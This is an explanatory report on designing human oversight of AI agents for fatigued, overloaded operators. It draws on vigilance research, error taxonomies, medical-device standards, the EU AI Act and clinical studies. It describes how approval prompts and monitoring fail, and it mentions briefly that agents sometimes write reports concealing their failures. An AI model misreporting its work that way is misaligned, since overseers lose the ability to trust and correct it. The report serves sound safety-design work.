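# Designing human oversight of AI for tired and overloaded operators

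## What supervising an AI agent asks of a person, and how fatigue and workload interfere

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor, check, correct or stop an automated system. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies routinely tell users of their AI products to check the output, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Whether overseers catch anything depends on their state, and they are often tired, busy or bored. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the Second World War, first at radar screens and later in industrial control rooms.

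An AI agent is a program that works through a task in repeated steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop: a language model produces a plan, the surrounding software turns the plan into actions such as editing a file or running a command, and the results go back into the model as input for the next round. A simple chatbot produces an answer and stops, whereas an agent changes things as it goes. The surrounding software can also hold an action back until a person allows or refuses it. That request is an approval prompt, and the person who supervises the system while it works is the operator. (AI companies also use "operator" for a business that deploys a model, which is a different thing.)

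Suppose an engineer is supervising four coding agents at half past six in the evening, ten hours after she started work. One is rewriting a payment module, two are repairing tests and the fourth is freeing disk space. She has answered about two hundred approval prompts since the morning, nearly all for harmless steps like running a test. The fourth agent requests permission to delete a folder. Its path is long and looks like those of the temporary folders she has been clearing all day, and another agent is waiting for her. She presses Enter without reading the path, and the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records.

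The harmful deletion she failed to stop is a miss, and stopping a harmless one would have been a false alarm. The scene is invented, but Mitchell and colleagues list silent file deletion, data leaks and unauthorised payments among the known risks of agents.

### The forms supervision takes

Supervising an agent can mean approving its actions one at a time, but the developer or operator can also set rules in advance for what the agent may do freely, what needs permission and what the software will always block. A rule against deleting anything outside the temporary folders would have worked as well at half past six, when the operator was tired, as it did at nine in the morning. But the rules may not cover every case. Agents are useful because nobody has to spell out their steps, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that for the same reason nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure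 beforehand.

Approving each action fills some of that gap, since the operator sees the action before it happens. But to judge each prompt properly, she needs to know the subject, remember the agent's plan and what it has already done, and work out what the action will lead to. She can avoid the prompts by granting a blanket approval, a standing permission for a whole class of actions, but then she no longer checks those actions before they happen.

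In live monitoring, the operator watches the agent's plans, commands and edits as they appear and steps in when something looks wrong. This can catch errors early, but the material is dense, and agents often generate it faster than anyone can read it.

An operator who reviews an agent's work afterwards can read it in one sitting, often as a list of the lines that changed. This suits work that she can undo, but it comes too late to stop an agent from permanently deleting a folder. She also needs the raw logs, because agents sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures.

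Most real arrangements mix these forms. In all of them, the engineer's job is also harder because she is a user as well as a supervisor. She wants the disk space freed and the tests repaired, and every careful refusal delays that work.

### Four causes behind the word "fatigue"

The engineer may have been tired, as most people would assume. Strictly, fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused by lost sleep, long hours or long effort on one task. But people also use the word for three other conditions that can affect someone who slept well.

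| Cause | How it produces a miss | What tends to relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep or long hours | The operator looks at the prompt but takes it in slowly or incompletely. | Sleep, shorter shifts, handing over to someone else |
| High workload: too many agents, prompts or tasks at once | The operator has no time to read the prompt, or has lost track of what that agent was doing. | Fewer agents per person, fewer decisions per hour |
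| Declining vigilance during a long watch for something rare | The harmful action crosses the screen after the operator has stopped looking for one. | Short watches, breaks, feedback, automatic alarms |
| Habituation: a weakening response to a repeated and usually harmless signal | The operator responds to the familiar look of the prompt before reading its content. | Fewer prompts, with the dangerous ones easy to tell apart |

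Fatigue and excessive workload need different remedies. A week's holiday gives an operator rest but does not make two hundred near-identical prompts more informative. Cutting the prompts to twenty reduces the workload, but an operator who has been awake since four in the morning will still be tired. A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. For example, an extra alarm helps an operator whose vigilance has slipped but adds to the load of one who already has too much to read.

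"Approval fatigue" is a confusing name because it doesn't imply that anyone is short of sleep. It refers to the decline in attention to approval prompts when there are many and few matter. Hospital researchers use "alert fatigue" for the same decline with clinical warnings, again without implying a lack of sleep.

The causes also make each other worse. For example, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, that lost sleep speeds up the decline in vigilance. The psychologist James Reason, in his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, describes fatigue as neither necessary nor sufficient for an error, though it makes one more likely. An incident report that lists only the operator's tiredness therefore identifies one contributing condition and may well miss the one that a developer could have changed.

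### Watching for rare failures

Research on vigilance began in 1943, when the British authorities asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job in which volunteers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first thirty minutes and then more slowly, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

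Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A line of text reminding the operator to "review carefully" is similar to such urging, so it may not help either.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may get worse at telling targets from everything else, become more reluctant to report them, or simply look away for a while, and these are hard to distinguish from the outside. The rarity of targets clearly matters. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and people caught a smaller proportion of these targets when they were rarer. A later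 analysis of thirty studies suggests this is because observers expect too many targets at first, then cut back their reports to match the actual rate. An engineer whose agents almost never do harm may adjust in the same way and become more reluctant to refuse as the day goes on.

That last step is an inference. Reading a command is a richer task than watching a clock hand, and Klein and Feltmate urge caution in applying laboratory results to real work. The kind of supervision matters too. Hemmerich and colleagues contrast driving on an empty highway, where almost nothing requires a response, with driving through a city at rush hour. Supervising one agent on a three-hour job is more like the highway, while supervising four agents that all raise prompts is more like the city, where workload and habituation probably do more harm than a lack of events. A developer therefore can't treat the thirty-minute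 figure as a constant in a specification.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove her from the system, but leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is watching the automatic system in case it fails. Such failures are rare, and people are bad at watching for rare events. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log to hold her attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can similarly press Enter two hundred times without noticing what they are approving.

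Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator cannot check each of an automatic system's decisions as it happens, because a company installs the system to decide faster than a person or take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the system because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should judge, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

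Taking over is difficult as well. Skills fade without use, and an operator who has not been running the process lacks an up-to-date understanding of it. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The engineer has no such time to prepare when an agent she last checked forty minutes ago prompts her. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

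Bainbridge overstated one point in writing that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers kept detecting some targets for two hours, and breaks restored much of their lost accuracy. The first half hour is not safe either, because accuracy fell fastest then. For design, unaided watching is still a poor last barrier against a rare and severe failure.

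It is less certain that all of this applies to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, and that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They anticipate the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but theirs is a position paper, and much of its support comes from other kinds of automation and from developers' accounts of their own work. Engineers who still write code themselves also probably keep more of their skill than plant operators who only watch.

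### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The four causes describe the operator's condition. A developer also needs to describe what the operator did. Safety engineers commonly do this with a classification that Reason developed, which starts from the operator's intention.

A slip is an action that does not go as planned. The engineer decides to refuse the deletion but presses the approval key, as she has all afternoon. In a lapse, memory fails. She means to check for a backup before answering, another agent interrupts her, and when she comes back she believes she has already checked. A mistake is an action that goes as planned when the plan is wrong. She reads the path, applies her usual rule that folders with such names are temporary, and approves the deletion. A violation is a deliberate departure from safety rules. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason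 describes violations as usually non-malevolent, since people intend the shortcut and not the harm. The engineer's company requires her to read every deletion request, but she skips the reading because she wants to go home.

Slips and lapses, mistakes, and violations need different remedies. According to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to skilled people doing familiar work, but better design can make them rarer and less harmful. Good training is the main defence against mistakes. For violations, the regulator recommends finding out why people break the rule, making the rule workable and explaining its purpose.

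Approving without reading is hard to classify. It could be a failure of recognition, which Reason finds more likely when a person is tired, hurried or not expecting a problem. It could equally be a routine violation, a shortcut the operator has taken so often that it has become a habit. The logged keystroke is the same in both cases. Even a deliberate shortcut may still be the developer's responsibility. Medical-device engineers, for example, call a deliberate act "abnormal use" only if it is beyond what the maker can reasonably control through the interface.

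Some rules make violations almost certain. British railway rules forbade shunters, the workers who couple wagons, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. Some couplings were too short to connect any other way, so shunters stood there, and some died. A rule that the operator must read every prompt can fail the same way. Two hundred prompts at two minutes each take six hours and forty minutes, leaving little of the working day for anything else.

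Too few staff can have the same effect. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized soon after leaving the harbour. Two officers had to supervise three widely spaced operations. Management had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge, and the master assumed the doors were shut because no one had told him otherwise. An operator who assumes an AI agent is working properly because it has reported no problems is in much the same position.

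Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts two responses to such events. The person approach is to blame the individual for carelessness and respond with discipline, retraining or another written procedure. The system approach is to expect errors and look for the conditions that provoke them. The main evidence for the system approach is that different people make errors in the same places. On British railways, a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger. Heavy traffic may explain some of that concentration, but Reason thinks those signals were badly placed or hard to see, which a railway can correct by moving them.

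Developers of AI agents can change conditions too, including how many prompts appear, what they look like and which actions the software blocks outright. HSE warns companies not to assume that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act on it immediately. A design that relies on the engineer reading her two-hundredth prompt as carefully as her first depends on that assumption. It was foreseeable that she would stop reading at some point, even if nobody could have predicted exactly when. Developers have to decide which of these predictable failures the design must allow for, and how.

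## Deciding which operator behaviour the design must allow for

Hospital staff silence alarms, reuse disposable parts and press the wrong key late in a shift, so makers of medical devices have long had to decide which of these acts their designs must withstand. Their vocabulary comes mainly from three documents. The first is the International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard, IEC 62366-1 (*Medical devices*, 2015). An amendment (*Medical devices*, 2020) changed some of the wording, and the commission publishes the standard and amendment together as a consolidated text (IEC, 2020). The second is the International Organization for Standardization's risk-management standard, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*, 2019). The third is the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering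 to Medical Devices* (2016).

| Term | Source | Must the act be deliberate? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use error | IEC | No | The act or omission leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. |
| Use error | FDA | No | The act or omission differs from what the maker expected. The result differs from what the user expected, does not come solely from device failure, and did or could cause harm. |
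| Abnormal use | IEC | Yes | The act violates normal use and is "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related ...". |
| Abnormal use | FDA | Yes | The act reflects "violative or reckless use or sabotage" beyond reasonable control through the interface. |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO | No | The maker did not intend the use, but it "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". |

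These definitions still apply when the operator is tired. Use errors can result from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the environment, and in 2020 IEC added stress level and shift length to the environmental features that can matter. If people will supervise agents at the end of a ten-hour day, the maker has to design for tired operators.

IEC treats a departure from the instructions as a use error only if the device then responds in a way the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. The engineer who approved about two hundred prompts in a day deleted a customer's records with the last one. If she left a hundred and fifty of the prompts unread, including the last, only that final approval was a use error, because the other unread approvals ran harmless steps as everyone wanted. A developer who records only use errors will find one bad event and miss the habit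 behind it, so unread approvals need to be counted separately.

The IEC definition of use error is also hard to apply to agents. It excludes device malfunctions, and an agent that proposes deleting the wrong folder has arguably malfunctioned. But the operator's job is to catch such proposals. Nearly every miss in human oversight starts with a system fault, so the definition could exclude nearly all of them. The FDA wording works better because it excludes only results caused "solely" by device failure. Under that wording, the developer has to analyse both the agent's proposal and the engineer's failure to stop it.

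### Where the standards disagree

The process in IEC 62366-1 covers normal use, which includes correct use and use error. A maker can use it to identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them. ISO 14971 has no category of abnormal use and instead sorts misuse by whether the maker could have predicted it. ISO adds in a note that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional. So a deliberate but predictable violation may be out of scope under IEC 62366-1 and in scope under ISO 14971.

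*Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged from ISO, works through such a case. A maker sells a device for single use and prints warnings against reusing it. Usability tests show that users know the correct use and understand the danger, but that some will probably reuse the device anyway. Because nothing in the user interface can control this reuse, it can count as abnormal use, which the usability process does not cover. The reuse is still readily predictable, so the maker must analyse the risk under ISO 14971 and may have to add controls outside the interface.

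The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, explains the difference by imagining two users. IEC 62366-1 deals with a good user who forgets, overlooks or misunderstands things, while ISO 14971 also deals with a bad user who ignores safety instructions in predictable ways. IEC added a diagram relating the two schemes in 2020, but a separate Johner Institute commentary found that the diagram left the line between abnormal use and use error unclear. Agarwal (2023) writes in *ISO 14971 Fundamentals* that industry does not understand foreseeable misuse well.

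The practical choice for an AI developer is to follow the wider of the two. A team that works only from the usability standard could rule out every deliberate shortcut and believe it had finished. That would be wrong even under that standard, since IEC notes that abnormal use does not relieve the manufacturer from considering controls outside the interface. For an agent, these controls could include backups, limits on what its account can delete, or having it work on a copy of the data, where it can do no lasting damage.

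### Why reasonable control matters

An act counts as abnormal use only if the operator broke a rule on purpose and the maker could not reasonably have controlled the act through the interface. The Johner Institute writes that the reason for the second condition "remains a secret of the standards committees", and suggests that it may reflect the final responsibility of the user or of the organisation that bought the device.

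The condition is useful, whatever the committees intended. Without it, a developer could ship an agent that raises two hundred near-identical prompts a day, tell operators to read each one, and classify every unread approval as abnormal use. Under the condition, the developer can't call a shortcut abnormal without first showing that no further reasonable change to the interface would have helped. That will be hard to show, because the developer can cut the number of prompts or make the dangerous ones look different.

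The right name for such a shortcut is less clear. An article on the trade website Medtec China argues that deliberate but controllable violations fall into a gap in IEC 62366-1. In one example, a patient's relative changes a ventilator's settings although she knows that only a technologist should. Her act is not normal use, because it breaks the rules, nor is it abnormal use, because adding user logins could easily have stopped her. The article warns that makers may treat acts in this gap as out of scope.

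The gap is real but narrower than the article suggests. IEC counts an intended but erroneous action as a use error unless it is abnormal use, so at least some of these cases are use errors. It is debatable whether a knowing shortcut is "erroneous", but a developer loses little by treating it as a use error. The FDA guidance similarly lists anticipated but inappropriate uses, such as "inappropriate user habits", as use-related hazards where the maker could have reduced the risk and did not.

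Medtec China also places a tired cardiologist's mistake between normal and abnormal use. After twelve hours of work, he accidentally sets the energy too high while treating an irregular heartbeat and permanently damages the patient's heart. According to the article, the use was not normal because he departed from standard practice, and not abnormal because he did so by accident. This is a misreading, because IEC includes use errors in normal use, and an exhausted professional's accidental wrong setting is plainly a use error.

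Deliberate disregard of safety information is a harder problem, because IEC gives it as an example of abnormal use. A developer could put "read every request before approving" in the manual and then cite that example when operators don't. But the standard ranks safe design first, then protective measures, and only then safety information and training. The maker also has to check that users can perceive and understand the information and that it supports correct use in the real working environment. An instruction to read all two hundred prompts fails that check because following it would take up most of the working day.

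### Three questions for sorting behaviour

A developer can combine the definitions into a short procedure and apply it to each thing an operator might do.

1. **Was it deliberate?** Did the operator knowingly depart from the instructions or from accepted practice? If not, treat it as a possible use error and put it in the risk analysis. If so, or if nobody can tell, go on.
2. **Was it predictable?** Would someone who knows the work have expected it, or have tests, logs or complaints shown it? If not, record why and move on. If so, it is reasonably foreseeable misuse and belongs in the risk analysis, deliberate or not.
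3. **Could design have controlled it?** If a reasonable change to the interface would have prevented the act or made it harmless, the act is not abnormal, and the developer should change the interface. If only measures outside the interface would work, the developer should consider those. If neither would, the remaining risk goes on record, and the developer tells the organisation that will use the system.

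Whether the operator acted intentionally matters least, and it cannot be determined from a keystroke log. If the interface could have prevented the harm, the developer has to address it whether or not the act was deliberate. Knowing the intention still helps in choosing a remedy, because a clearer display does little for an operator who understands the danger but is in a hurry.

Predictability is a matter of degree. The Johner Institute's proposal that one past occurrence makes an act reasonably foreseeable seems too strict for software with millions of users, some of whom will eventually do almost anything. It also fits poorly with ISO's phrase "readily predictable". One past occurrence is still a good reason to look at the act more closely. The institute is more persuasive when it separates what a maker could not have foreseen from what the maker merely failed to foresee. Its example of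 unforeseeable misuse is a surgeon using a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental microsurgery on the nervous system, which is more unusual than anything a bored or overloaded operator does with an approval button.

The developer can call the behaviour predictable without knowing how often it occurs. IEC states that there is no validated technique for predicting how likely a person is to make a use error. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance suggests watching people use the product, first in simulation and then in actual use, and notes that a maker's ability to anticipate misuse grows over the product's life. The developer therefore needs to repeat the sorting after release.

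### Six cases

| What the operator does | Deliberate? | Predictable? | Could design control it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | Often impossible to tell | Yes | Yes, through the interface | The design must allow for it |
| Misreads a command | No | Yes | Yes, through the interface | Use error; the design must allow for it |
| Chooses "always allow" to stop the prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes, by limiting what the permission covers | The design must allow for it |
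| Turns on a mode, supplied by the developer, that skips all permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, by restricting or removing the mode | The design must allow for it |
| Lets a colleague approve under her login | Yes | Yes | Partly | Foreseeable misuse; make the legitimate route easier |
| Approves a harmful action as sabotage | Yes | As a type of event, but rarely in the particular case | Hardly at all through the interface | Abnormal use; rely on security measures |

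*Approving without reading* has the same result whether or not the operator did it deliberately. The harm depends on what the agent asked to do, so the developer can limit it most directly by deciding which actions a single keypress can approve.

*Misreading a command* is the simplest case. Suppose the agent proposes a line that lists the files in a folder and then, after a semicolon, deletes them. The operator reads the first half and approves. She may have looked carelessly, or she may not know what the semicolon does. The developer doesn't need to know which to decide what the design must allow for, because the deletion can be shown on its own line in either case. The Johner Institute recalls similar arguments about users who entered a laboratory value in the wrong unit, and gives them as one reason the 2015 edition of the usability standard dropped its finer classes of error.

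*Choosing "always allow"* breaks no rule if the interface offers the button and company policy permits its use. The operator expects fewer interruptions and gets them, but she probably doesn't expect that permission to delete temporary files will, three hours later, cover a folder she has never seen. The developer decided what the button covers, so the developer can exclude irreversible actions, let the permission expire at the end of the session, or show the operator what she has already granted. Blanket approval is also common enough among people who supervise agents that any developer should expect it.

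A developer cannot plausibly describe an operator's turning on a skip-all-permissions mode as beyond its control, because the developer built, documented and shipped that feature. Turning it on may even count as normal use, which IEC defines partly as operation according to the instructions. In the Johner Institute's example of abnormal use, a hospital technician disables the safety alarms on a respirator so that they won't go off needlessly. The technician's motive is much the same as the operator's, since both have had too many interruptions and remove a protection to get on with the work, but the technician defeats a safeguard that the maker meant to stay on.

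The institute's one-sentence respirator example leaves out how the technician silenced the alarms, and the label of abnormal use depends on that. If he cut a wire to the loudspeaker, the maker could have done little through the interface. If he chose "alarms off" in a menu, the maker could have left that option out or made the alarms return after a few minutes.

A mode that lets the agent run without approval prompts is reasonable for some work, such as an overnight run on a disposable copy of a project, where nobody is there to answer prompts and the agent can do little damage. If the developer offers this mode, they can treat unattended work as an intended use with its own risk analysis. They can also have the software block the mode wherever the agent can reach real customer data, instead of relying on a warning beside the switch, which is the weakest control available.

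*Letting a colleague approve under one's login* is a clear violation, because the log then records the wrong person and the colleague may know nothing about what the agent has been doing. Requiring a login was the remedy for the relative at the ventilator, but it doesn't work here because operators share their logins. More frequent password checks might help, though they also add interruptions. The developer should ask why the operator does this. If she is exhausted and wants someone else to take over, handing over is sensible, but sharing her login is an unsafe way to do it. A handover function that takes ten seconds, logs the colleague in under his own name and shows him a summary of the agent's recent actions would remove most of the reason for sharing.

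*Sabotage* is the most familiar kind of abnormal use. An operator with authority to approve deletions can approve a ruinous one on purpose, and redesigning the approval prompt will not stop her. The developer should still consider backups, a second approver for the most damaging actions and a record that the operator cannot alter, but as part of the security analysis, because these measures guard against an adversary rather than a tired operator.

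### Does this excuse careless operators?

Five of the six cases are the developer's responsibility, which invites an obvious objection. The engineer is a paid professional whose employer told her to read deletion requests. If her failure to read one counts as a design problem, she has less reason to be careful, and the developer seems to be responsible for everything anyone does with the product. After any accident, someone can also think of a screen that would have prevented it.

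Neither standard requires a maker to consider misuse that it could not reasonably foresee. In the Johner Institute's account, an annex to IEC 62366-1 adds that no standard can address unforeseeable actions. Controls also have to be reasonable. Forcing the operator to wait two minutes at every prompt might prevent some unread approvals, but it would make the agent useless and push people towards turning the prompts off. Nor does a developer have to eliminate every risk it analyses. ISO lets the maker decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the maker must set objective criteria for this.

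The complaint also wrongly assumes that any responsibility the developer takes on is taken away from the operator. An employer can discipline someone for sharing a login, and the developer can still build a faster handover. The standards set out what a maker must examine before an accident, while contracts and courts determine who pays afterwards. A developer does not admit liability for a predictable shortcut by documenting it.

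Employers are also partly responsible, because they set shift lengths and the number of agents each person supervises, and the developer often can't change either. The developer can state how many agents one person can safely supervise, and have the software warn when an operator exceeds that number. An employer that ignores a clear limit takes on much of the responsibility, but the developer should still expect some employers to ignore it.

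The worry about hindsight is harder to dismiss, because "reasonable" and "readily predictable" can be interpreted broadly or narrowly. Once the customer's records are gone, the deletion will look more predictable than it did beforehand. The best protection is a dated record of what the developer considered, what it expected operators to do and why it rejected particular controls. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance recommends a similar precaution for criteria of acceptable risk, which the maker should set before the assessment starts because the results could otherwise influence them.

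### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts a version of this idea into law. As adopted in 2024, Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. ISO's definition does not mention other systems, but including them suits agents well because one agent's output is often another's input, and an operator may be approving requests that a second agent triggered.

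Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. Providers must evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, so it is limited to what the provider can control, much like the medical standards. It also ranks remedies in a similar order, with design first, then measures against the remaining risks, then information and training.

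An operator who approves without reading may not be misusing the system in the Act's sense, because she is using it for its intended purpose, though badly. The provider must still address the risk, since Article 9 also covers foreseeable risks in intended use.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. An operator can know about this bias and still be too tired or busy to resist it. The article does not mention fatigue or workload, but a provider could hardly call oversight effective if it worked only for rested people with few prompts to answer.

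Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. But the duties in Articles 9 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk. The coding agents in the engineer's example probably would not, unless they formed part of a regulated product or served one of the Act's listed purposes.

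The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

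The Omnibus also clarified the grace period for systems already on the market. Under the 2024 text, most older systems come under these duties only when their design changes significantly. Developers revise agents often, so a provider that hopes to rely on the grace period should work out early whether adding an approval screen or a skip-all mode would end it.

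## What clinical studies show about fatigue, workload and interruptions

To choose what to fix first, a developer needs some idea of how much more often operators make errors when they are short of sleep or overloaded. Hospital researchers have followed doctors and nurses through thousands of hours of work and compared how many errors they made under different conditions. One of the largest of these studies found the opposite of what the researchers expected.

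### Shorter shifts, with and without extra staff

American hospitals have long had trainee doctors work shifts of 24 hours or more. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, tested shorter shifts in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Each intern, a doctor in the first year of training, worked a traditional schedule with shifts of up to 34 hours in one unit, and a schedule that limited shifts to about 16 hours in the other. The researchers paired schedules with units at random. Observers followed the interns day and night, and two doctors who did not know which schedule the intern was working judged each suspected error.

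Interns made 36% more serious errors on the long shifts than on the short ones, counting errors that harmed a patient or could easily have done so. The rates were 136.0 and 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common on the long shifts, although that ratio compares 24 errors with 3. Preventable injuries were also more common, but the difference could have been chance, and the trial was too small to tell. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures*, Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004) studied twenty interns on the same two schedules. The interns slept nearly an hour more each day on the shorter schedule and had fewer lapses of attention.

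The trial's main weakness is that the observers knew which schedule they were watching. It also covered only one hospital. For a designer, though, the staffing matters most. The hospital added a fourth intern to the usual three, so the interns slept more without anyone having to look after more patients.

The ROSTERS trial, reported in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), compared schedules with and without 24-hour shifts in six American children's intensive care units. Each unit collected data for eight months on each schedule, in random order. The units had to find the staff themselves. Residents (doctors in specialist training) slept 52.9 hours a week on the schedule with shorter shifts, compared with 49.1 on the other. They slept less than four hours on 9% of days, compared with 25%.

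They still made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and periods, the increase was 53% (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). The number of patients per resident had also risen from 6.7 to 8.8.

The pattern across hospitals suggests that the extra patients caused the extra errors. Errors increased at the three units where residents already had the most patients and fell at the unit where they had the fewest. Initial workloads differed widely, with four or five patients per resident at one site and ten at another, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*.

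The statistical evidence is weaker. Shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46% when the researchers adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, and by 26% when they sorted the workloads into four groups. With three groups, errors appeared to rise by 32%. Because the estimate changes sign with the grouping, it can't show how much of the effect was due to workload. The French intensive-care guidelines, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, report that the difference disappeared after adjustment, but the data don't support so definite a conclusion. The trial also did not assign workloads at random, and handovers between doctors became more frequent at all six sites. Workload is still the most plausible explanation. Even if that explanation is wrong, the trial shows that doctors can sleep more and still make more errors if other parts of the job change at the same time.

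Losing sleep impairs people, but trials of new rotas have had mixed results. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which doctors' test performance dropped by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. At that level, the average tired doctor would score below about 93% of rested ones. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review from 2025, covers six randomised trials that measured residents' sleepiness, attention or burnout. One found fewer attentional failures on shorter shifts, while several found no difference. The French guidelines also cite a trial that compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care and found no difference in harm to patients.

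### Interruptions and multitasking

For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues watched 98 nurses in two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 doses of medicine, then compared what they saw with the patients' charts. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four, and experienced nurses did no better than new ones.

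In the raw totals from the paper's abstract, however, interrupted doses were no more likely to involve a clinical error than uninterrupted ones. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 507 of the 2,005 doses they gave without interruption (25.3%), which leaves 560 of the 2,266 interrupted doses (24.7%). The error rate was clearly higher for doses with several interruptions, reaching 38.9% with three, although only about 175 doses fell into that group. The 12.7% figure comes from a statistical model and depends on how well the model separates the effect of interruptions from everything else that makes a dose difficult. A very sick patient, for example, could cause both more interruptions and more errors.

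A much smaller study of emergency doctors writing prescriptions gave a clearer result. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, shadowed 36 doctors for 120 hours and had a pharmacist check the 239 orders they wrote. Doctors made clinical errors, such as choosing the wrong drug, at 2.8 times the usual rate when someone interrupted them. The confidence interval is wide (1.2 to 6.5) because there were only 27 clinical errors. Multitasking had its clearest effect on procedural errors, such as leaving the frequency off an order, which rose by 86%.

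In the same paper, doctors who reported below-average sleep had a clinical error rate 16 times higher than those who reported a normal night. People are likely to quote this figure but shouldn't, because the two groups averaged 5.6 and 6.7 hours of sleep, and an hour's difference is very unlikely to matter that much. Only 11 of the 56 sessions with sleep data fell into the short-sleep group. The same model put the most junior doctors' error rate at 56 times the consultants', with an interval from 4 to 761, so 27 errors were plainly too few to support its estimates. *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, a survey of 661 medical residents, gives a more believable figure. Residents who slept less than six hours had 1.66 times the odds of reporting an error, although people who feel exhausted may also remember their errors differently.

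Workload had no effect in the emergency department study, but the researchers measured it as the ratio of patients to doctors across the department. That ratio can stay the same while one doctor has five urgent cases and another has none, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an individual doctor's workload.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who gets interrupted. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues, 2014), nurses checked chemotherapy doses in a simulated clinic, a task much like approving an agent's action. More nurses made errors when they were interrupted. Among interrupted nurses, 16 out of 18 made an error when verifying the volume in a syringe, and 11 out of 19 still did after the researchers redesigned the task.

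Other experiments did not detect any harm from interruptions. In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, interrupting doctors did not make their diagnoses worse in any of three experiments. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency doctors stopped listening to a student describe a patient in order to read a heart tracing. The switch had no measurable effect on how accurately they read it.

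The difference may be due to the task. An interruption can make a nurse checking a dose lose her place in a series of steps, whereas a doctor reading a tracing has everything she needs on one sheet. None of these studies tested that explanation. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that interruptions were associated with higher mental workload and slower work in several studies, but with more task errors in only one.

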